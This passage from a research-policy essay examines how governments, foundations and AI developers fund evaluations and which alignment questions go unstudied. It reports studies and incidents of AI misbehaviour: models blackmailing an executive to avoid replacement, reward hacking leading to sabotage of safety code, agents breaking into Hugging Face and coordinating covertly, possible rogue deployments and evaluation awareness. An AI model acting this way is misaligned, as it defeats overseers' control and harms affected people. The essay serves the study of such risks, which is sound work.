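The six consortium members' earlier customers may therefore still influence what the Commission gets. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the members as FAR.AI (a nonprofit that does safety research and red teaming), SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp. The AI Safety Fund had already supported biological tests by SecureBio and Nemesys. According to SecureBio (2026), this is its second major government contract for such work, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In biology, then, the Commission has mostly ordered the same kind of work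 as earlier funders.

The Commission got different work on social harms by hiring different people. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice, is developing the risk models and evaluations until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford, but none of the specialists that developers usually invite. This fits Myers's finding that researchers mostly apply for money in areas where they already work.

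FAR.AI is the exception. It leads the weapons lot and will also do red teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. It seems to be broadening its work for a government customer, but it may already have had the skills, since bidders usually need relevant experience to win.

The whole tender is worth about €3 million a year, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend on their programme. It can keep some specialists working on manipulation, but it won't train many of the field's newcomers.

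### What the British institute studies and what it buys

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much of its research itself. Its 2025 *Our Research Agenda* covers six risk domains. Cyber misuse, dual-use science and autonomous systems match developers' lists, but criminal misuse, societal resilience and human influence mostly do not.

The human influence team uses laboratory studies with volunteers to examine open persuasion, emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. In one study, a detective chats with another player to work out that player's gender. The other player is instructed to be honest or deceptive, and either player can be an AI. The team also planned to study whether long contact with a relationship-seeking model changes what people want, and whether taking a model's advice on health or careers leaves them better off. In June 2026 UK AISI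 published RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

Some of the institute's other plans would suit a developer's safety team. It wants to measure how prone models are to preserve themselves and subvert controls, and to find ways of sampling very rare behaviour. Its agenda is only a statement of intent, and it withholds part of its plans for security reasons.

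UK AISI's outside purchases are much narrower than its own research. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from the institute's parent department, records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, chosen from 18 bidders. DSIT (2025) also paid £2.3 million for running a fund to "massively increase the number of evaluations" of dangerous capabilities. UK AISI's *Evals bounty* asked outsiders for tests of autonomous systems in particular.

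An evaluation firm that hired for these contracts would therefore hire much the same people as one that followed the developers. The institute may have had enough psychologists and too few people to build agent tasks. It did fund broader work through grants. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 for research on protecting societal systems such as healthcare and financial markets.

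The institute's work for developers is similarly narrow. Its tests of o3 for OpenAI, for instance, left out human influence. Short deadlines are a likely reason, though the institute can later run experiments with volunteers on public models.

### Alignment research paid for by a coalition

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on preventing misalignment rather than tests for it. The project began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, as do philanthropies and the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes.

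The project funds work on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them. It received more than 800 applications, of which the institute shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals before the 60 awards were made.

The grants went well beyond the usual evaluation specialists. Economists including Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are studying how rules and incentives could constrain AI systems, and what happens if designers make a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. A vendor would struggle to sell either project to a developer as a pre-release test. The programme may be short-lived. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar one is unlikely in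 2026.

### Foundations and METR's donors

Philanthropic funding is more separate from developers' budgets than the Alignment Project's funding is, but one of the largest philanthropic calls for proposals is closer to developers' priorities. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better capability evaluations. It wanted to test AI agents on tasks that would ideally take world-class experts several days. Its suggested subjects included AI research, situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as being in a test) and adaptation to hostile environments.

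The resemblance to Anthropic's 2024 call is partly deliberate. Open Philanthropy argued that many plans for governing AI depend on knowing what models can do, and cited the kind of commitments found in developers' safety frameworks. One reader objected that these frameworks were "safety-washing". The reply was that developers were not the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't determine deployment decisions in the long term.

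The call also covered two subjects that developers had said less about. Its full text, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, says that nobody yet understands the way many capabilities scale, or how much they will gain from later improvements such as better prompts and tools. The funder also wanted research on how much access outside evaluators need and how to secure it. Developers have an obvious reason not to commission this research, because it might find that they should give evaluators more access.

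Propensity evaluations were not among the three areas, but the same funder ran a separate call for technical safety research, so their absence is weak evidence of its priorities. It also gives money without setting a topic. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 as general support, so Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks the industry, can choose its own questions.

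The work that METR's donors fund has changed over time. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a research institute, to monitor AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. METR plans to use the roughly $71 million pledged by August 2026 to study autonomous capabilities, track recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones), evaluate monitoring systems, assess risks and investigate incidents.

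Capabilities and self-improvement are on developers' lists, but the other projects examine companies as much as models. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, concluded that AI agents inside four developers plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Testing one model before release couldn't settle this, because the answer depends on how a company runs and watches all its agents. METR drew up these plans itself, so they show what an evaluator does with donors' money more than what the donors would have commissioned.

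The table compares these programmes with what Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked outsiders to do. A dash means the subject isn't one of the programme's stated priorities.

| Subject | EU tender | UK institute's agenda | Coefficient Giving's call | METR's 2026 plans | On developers' lists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | – | – | Both |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | – | – | Both |
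| Autonomy and loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Yes | – | – | Anthropic, 2024 |
| Wider social effects | Yes | Yes | – | – | Anthropic |
| Ordinary crime, such as fraud | – | Yes | – | – | Neither |
| Monitoring of a developer's own agents | – | Yes | – | Yes | Neither, though both have allowed it |
| Investigation of incidents | – | – | – | Yes | Neither |
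| Outsiders' access to models | – | – | Yes | – | Neither |

Governments therefore differ from developers mainly in which harms they study. METR's plans and Coefficient Giving's call focus on harms closer to those developers choose, but also cover how companies behave and what outsiders can see. Every buyer in the table is interested in autonomy, so developers' money can't be the only reason for that interest.

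Commissioned work can also be compared with researchers' own priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes dangerous capabilities, propensities and loss of control in its chapter on assessing risk, much as developers would. It also includes forecasting downstream impact, the safety of whole systems, and metrology, the science of measurement. Of these three, the European and British work on social harms is closest to forecasting downstream impact. The list groups subjects by type without ranking them, so it supports funding downstream work but can't show that such work should come before another virology test.

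### Shared money, staff and ideas

These funders have ties to developers, which makes the comparison less clean. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its list of the advisory board that guides the Alignment Project's research focus includes academics, the head of Redwood Research and a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, who is marked as still to be confirmed. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood. It also contains many questions of its own, arranged by academic discipline, and welcomes proposals outside them.

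Former employees may bring a developer's view of which dangers matter, but they also know which questions their old employer avoided. Although their influence can't explain why the institute studies crime and emotional attachment to chatbots, it may help explain the institute's interest in controlling AI agents inside developers, which an outsider might not have thought to examine.

Some philanthropists have also invested in developers. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first funding round and that the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt. Tallinn is a main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Moskovitz is a main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports the Alignment Project. METR lists both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. The announcement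 doesn't show what the three investors own today or whether their investments affected any grants. All three may have invested and donated because they shared a belief that AI would be powerful and dangerous, rather than because of pressure from a customer.

METR has moved further from developers over time. It was open to gifts from developers' employees before it ruled them out. Its founder, Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that senior decision-makers could not give and that such gifts had to stay below half of METR's funding.

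These links make the foundations a poor control group. If a foundation and a developer both want tests of AI research, they may agree because they share beliefs, and nobody can tell how much they would agree otherwise. Differences between funders' and developers' priorities are more informative. Governments, for example, also have links to developers but still ordered work on manipulation.

### Who would write the brief

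Developers sometimes fund research on questions they don't usually commission. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have paid into both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. The Safety Fund, which developers set up, has favoured biology and cyberattacks, while the Alignment Project, which a government institute runs, paid for economics and learning theory. The two had different purposes from the start, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that whoever writes the brief can influence what gets studied more than the funders do.

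Plans to reform the funding of evaluations should say who decides what evaluators test. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

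The fund Koivula and Tlaie propose would break the financial link between an evaluator and the company it assesses, but it would do less to change what evaluators study. They want the fund to publish a set of approved evaluation methods, developed with industry, academia and nonprofits, but they don't say who would choose the threat domains. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could start the fund, possibly by expanding the AI Safety Fund. Without a rule about topics, the new fund might keep the AI Safety Fund's priorities.

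Their test for assessors carries a similar risk. It would require a track record in red teaming, for example, and developers have largely decided who could build one. The fund could end up supporting the groups that developers already pay, like the independent agency in Holman and Bruner's model. It could avoid this by reserving some money for subjects that no contributor requested and accepting other experience for that work, such as clinical research on dependence.

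In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), a group centred on Oxford, distinguish four ways to develop an evaluation: a government builds it itself, a government works with contractors, a third party builds it with a grant, or an AI company builds it. They propose nine criteria and a two-step sorting process to find organisations that are both capable and suitable. Their main concerns include conflicts of interest when companies assess their own models, and the information and skill that a good test requires.

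These criteria help match a builder to an evaluation that somebody has already decided is worth having. Who makes that decision differs across the four routes. A company chooses the question when it builds its own test, and a government normally does when it builds or contracts for one. With a grant, who chooses depends on the call for proposals. Open Philanthropy's call specified three areas, whereas a general-support grant leaves the choice to the evaluator.

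Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accreditation and help connecting evaluators with AI companies. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for experts' views on how independent and how qualified external evaluators should be. Such rules could exclude evaluators with a financial stake in the result, but they wouldn't change what evaluators study, since an accredited and fully independent virologist would still test virology. For manipulation to be studied, somebody has to put it in the specification, as the Commission did when it made it a separate lot.

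## Alignment questions that lack a paying developer

An alignment question that appears in nobody's specification may go unstudied because no customer will pay for the work. One way to check is to ask whether the study could go ahead if a foundation offered to cover its full cost. If so, the lack of a customer is probably the obstacle. Otherwise, something else is preventing it. Perhaps nobody knows how to do the study, outsiders lack access, publishing the answer would be dangerous, or the developer has already done the work privately. The question may also not be worth funding.

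Six questions seem to lack a paying developer. One of them, how often models from rival developers deceive, sabotage or overreach in the same situations, is nevertheless well studied. Developers have little reason to buy a comparison that might rank them badly, yet they have produced much of this work themselves. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, placed 16 models from several companies in a simulated office, where each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results.

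Comparing unreleased models is harder. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those incidents came from the companies' own reports, so a developer that searched harder would look worse. This weakens the comparison, but researchers are clearly not neglecting the subject.

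### How training produces a bad tendency

A propensity evaluation can show that a finished model deceives people. Which parts of its training made it do so, and whether it would have behaved well without them, are separate questions.

Researchers can answer this on a small scale. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered too. The team came mainly from nonprofits and universities and used a training service that OpenAI sold to the public.

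In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, with colleagues from Redwood Research, reported an experiment in which they taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be cheated. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of runs. Only a developer could have run this experiment on its own training tasks.

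So a workable method exists, but outsiders have not been able to apply it to a model that has done real damage. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR described what a full investigation would need. According to The Decoder, investigators would search the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training. Ideally, they would also remove part of the training data and check how the resulting model behaves (an ablation).

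Ablations, which involve retraining a model without some of its training tasks, could be very expensive. If investigators suspected ten sets of tasks of causing a behavior and removed them one at a time, they would need ten new training runs, plus an unaltered run for comparison. At a hypothetical $5 million per run, that would cost $55 million, most of what METR raised in six months. Testing every combination of the ten sets would take 1,024 runs.

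OpenAI allowed a much smaller investigation. The investigators planned to spend two days on its premises, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. They couldn't query the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. One critic complained that the terms limited the investigators to seven questions about a single week of activity and kept them from asking how the behaviour had arisen.

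Foundation funding would not have changed those terms. Developers also do some of this work privately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the training of the models it covers is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. The argument draws partly on Anthropic's experience with training processes it deliberately designed to be adversarial.

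Lack of access best explains the gap, but access depends partly on demand, because developers mostly admit outsiders to answer questions the developers want answered. The developer's lack of interest may therefore explain a good deal of the gap, though the lack of a fee explains little. OpenAI may also have withheld access to the model for security reasons, and the public record doesn't show whether security or lack of interest mattered more.

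### Whether alignment tests predict behaviour in real use

Much of the value of propensity testing depends on whether a model that scores worse than another on a test of deception also deceives people more in ordinary work. METR gave propensity tests little weight in its Frontier Risk Report because it doubts them. Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations of its own report that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

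Checking a test requires counting what models actually did, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how large that count can be. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyberattack evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

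Most of those transcripts appear to come from evaluations, training and other internal work, so the scan provides little evidence of how Claude treats customers. The incidents are also hard to classify, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to real systems. A researcher could count the break-ins as real misbehaviour or as ordinary behaviour in a badly built test.

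In December 2025, OpenAI described "production evaluations", which replay real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would respond. This should make it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested, but the method works less well for agents whose actions change the world around them.

A validation study would compare test scores with real misconduct across many models, and no single developer has enough data to do this. With five models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That threshold falls to 0.63 with ten models and 0.44 with 20. A company that has released five comparable models could easily miss a useful relationship, so several rivals would need to pool their records.

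The lack of a paying customer explains part of this gap. As with the Framingham Heart Study, every company would benefit from the results, but no single company has much reason to pay for them. A foundation could pay instead, but it couldn't buy the usage records, which contain customers' private conversations and show how often each company's models misbehave. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as deception in a real conversation, where there is no recorded correct answer to check against.

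### Failures among many agents

Agents that behave acceptably alone might do harm together, and testing them one at a time would not reveal it. The break-in at Hugging Face made this a practical concern. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents using an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack over several days. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute.

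Some of the agents' behavior depended on the other agents. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets, or thought that seeing an answer had spoiled their own attempt, agreed to take risks to benefit the group. One agent vetoed a plan to trick people, and another decided the whole activity was malicious and stayed out. Testing each agent separately would have revealed little about how readily the others could recruit it.

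Studying such a group is expensive. The investigators analysed about a week of activity using tokens that OpenAI supplied, worth about $400,000 at list prices. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had played a minor part in the incident. In one case an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. The investigators had no specific evidence that this failure was deliberate, but it shows that the method needs improvement.

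Before the break-in, research on this subject was mostly theory and small experiments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divided the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Developers have provided a little money for the subject through their AI Safety Fund, which has awarded two grants for work on systems of several agents.

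Whether developers will pay for research on how AI agents behave in groups depends on whose agents are involved. A developer that runs many of its own agents has a strong reason to study how they behave together, especially after an incident. Nobody has the same reason to study how one company's agents bargain with another's or edit the same software, because each developer can blame the other's model and neither can see all the records.

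Outsiders can study that second situation without permission by buying ordinary access to several public models and letting them interact. Money would therefore help a lot, and the lack of a paying customer is a reasonable explanation for how little has been done. The work may also have been a low priority, at least before 2026, because earlier agents could barely finish a long task alone. If weak models were the main obstacle, research on groups of agents should now grow quickly even without new customers.

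### Slow effects on users

Researchers have rarely studied whether using a model for months changes what people believe or how much they depend on it. Existing studies usually last weeks.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a text or voice version and to a type of conversation, such as personal or open-ended. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more.

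Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive 19 models were on 707 political issues, with 76,977 British participants. Among those contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained. The UK government's AI Security Institute led the study, which needed no unreleased model. But each participant had only a brief conversation, so the study can't show what happens to someone who asks the same model for advice every day.

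A foundation could pay for a longer trial. Giving 1,000 volunteers $20 a week for a year would cost about $1 million, plus staff, and the researchers could use a public model. However, the developer might replace the model during the trial. The researchers would also lack the developer's records of how millions of people use the model, which matter if serious harm is rare.

The lack of a paying customer explains the shortage of research on this question better than on the other four remaining questions. Even so, developers have not ignored the subject. OpenAI helped run the four-week trial, and Anthropic's $5 million in grants for wellbeing research may pay for longer ones. People also disagree about how much funding the subject deserves. Someone who thinks AI may soon escape human control could reasonably prefer to spend the $1 million on testing agents, and someone who treats distressed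 teenagers could reasonably object.

### How fast AI speeds up research inside a developer

AI models increasingly help to build their successors. If this makes a developer much faster at improving its models, outsiders will have less time to test each one before the next arrives. The precise question is how much faster the developer is improving its models than before, and how much of the increase comes from AI.

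Outsiders can make a start with public data. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of models' abilities. It prepared the data in four ways, such as including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and its broad conclusions held in all four. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, this implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

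Experiments that measure how much AI helps programmers have become harder to run. METR had programmers do some tasks without AI, but many no longer wanted to, and some held back the tasks on which AI would help most. METR (2026) therefore planned to try shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, along with questionnaires and records of how people use AI.

When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of its models automating research, it relied partly on a small staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little information about the risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

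Much better evidence came from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on an assessment there between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. As usual, METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

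Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a composite score that combines many benchmarks. The estimates vary a lot with the choice of data:

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
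| Composite score, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Composite score, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Composite score, all developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models, and Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025 that could make the later increase look larger than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models matter most. With public models alone, a sceptic could conclude that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

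METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but called this judgement very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0 in a doubled rate of progress, so without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute did not explain the change. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa points out that this is different from how much faster overall progress is, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

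The assessment also corrected what the public knew about Anthropic's earlier statements, which nobody could have done from public documents. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and described it as plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

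The drawback was Anthropic's redactions, which keep readers from checking most of the reasoning. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster (AP, 2026).

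That defence combines public safety with Anthropic's commercial interest. If the details would help rivals accelerate, publishing them could be dangerous as well as commercially harmful to the company, so both considerations favour redaction. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material is dangerous and how much is only commercially valuable. A confidential reader with no stake in the company, such as a government institute, could judge this. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's blunter suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

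Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for a lighter review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing. Anthropic let METR see far more for the assessment METR published in November, but then redacted much of what METR had learned. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence, but more of it is likely to be secret.

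The lack of a fee did not prevent this study. Donors paid METR's staff, the question was already in Anthropic's safety framework, and the work went ahead once the company agreed. If Anthropic had refused, no grant could have replaced its data. Access remains the main obstacle to similar assessments of other developers.

### Weighing the explanations

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each explanation contributes to the gap that remains in each subject.

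| Question | No method yet | No access | Danger in publishing | Private in-house work | Low priority on the merits | Missing customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How training causes a bad tendency | Some | Strong | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Whether tests predict real behaviour | Strong | Strong | Weak | Some | Weak | Some |
| Failures among many agents | Strong | Some | Weak | Some | Some, before 2026 | Some |
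| Slow effects on users | Weak | Some | Weak | Some | Disputed | Strong |
| Speed of AI research inside a developer | Some | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |

The lack of a paying developer matters most for questions that researchers can study with public models and volunteers, because money is then most of what they lack. When the evidence is held inside a company, paying evaluators more would do little because they still couldn't examine it. The ratings for in-house work are the least reliable, since a developer might have answered one of these questions privately without leaving any public sign of it.

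### Evidence before audits

Most plans for outside evaluation assume that a developer will make a safety claim and an auditor will check it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this approach is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

The argument starts from the state of the science, which Cotra calls "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught models to do well on them. Companies' public claims about this danger are also too vague to prove or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. An auditor who checked every existing claim perfectly would therefore still leave much of the danger unexamined.

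Cotra wants third parties to focus on producing evidence instead. They would form hypotheses about the risk, look for creative ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could. Other companies could then copy what works, since competitors mostly learn about each other's methods from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the quality of the evaluators' work.

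If Cotra is right, a large market for audits could worsen the neglect of some questions. Developers and regulators would pay evaluators to check claims that companies had already made, so evaluators would hire people who are good at checking. That would leave fewer people to study questions that no company had made claims about.

METR stands to benefit from this argument because it does the kind of investigation Cotra recommends. Its experience also shows that checking can be useful while the science is young. METR didn't need a theory of how AI might escape control to find that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer. An auditor could similarly confirm that a monitoring system was on, or that a company had searched all the transcripts it said it had.

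The assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after the essay, was an early test of how much evidence a developer would let an investigator share. It fell well short of what Cotra wanted. Cotra had accepted that redactions would prevent perfect transparency and cited METR's Hugging Face report as an example that came fairly close. A developer may find it easier to release evidence about an embarrassing incident that is already public than about how it builds better models.

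Producing evidence may also take too long. Cotra (2026) recalls in *Science and speculation* that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, roughly 80 years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. Scientific standards of proof are deliberately demanding, which makes results more trustworthy but delays agreement. But AI developers release new models every few months, and Krywko finds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

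### A question that one developer opened

Model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter morally, seems like a subject no developer would want outsiders to study. It is not on the usual lists of dangerous capabilities, and a finding that AI systems do have such experiences or interests could make a company's main product ethically awkward to sell. The methods are also poor, because philosophers disagree about what consciousness is and a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

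Anthropic took up model welfare anyway, hiring a researcher to work on it in 2024 and announcing a research programme in April 2025. A month later, its system card for Claude Opus 4 included a welfare assessment, with experiments on which tasks the model preferred and how it behaved when talking to another copy of itself. Eleos AI Research, a small nonprofit that specialises in the subject, interviewed the model before release and warned against taking its answers at face value, because they changed with how the questions were framed. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters.

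Philosophers and scientists published a long report on consciousness in AI in 2023, before Anthropic took up the subject, and some of them later worked at Eleos. But academics could not test a frontier model before its release until a developer invited them, so one company's interest was enough to turn a mostly philosophical debate into a type of evaluation.

The example counts against the idea that developers consider only risks that several companies share or that their safety frameworks name. It also weakens the excuse that a question must wait for a good method, because Anthropic published a first attempt at assessing whether a model has experiences even though there is no agreed test. But interviews with a model are cheap and reveal little about how the company trained it. An investigation of which training runs made a model deceptive would cost far more and reveal far more, so Anthropic's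 openness about welfare is only weak evidence that a developer would welcome it.
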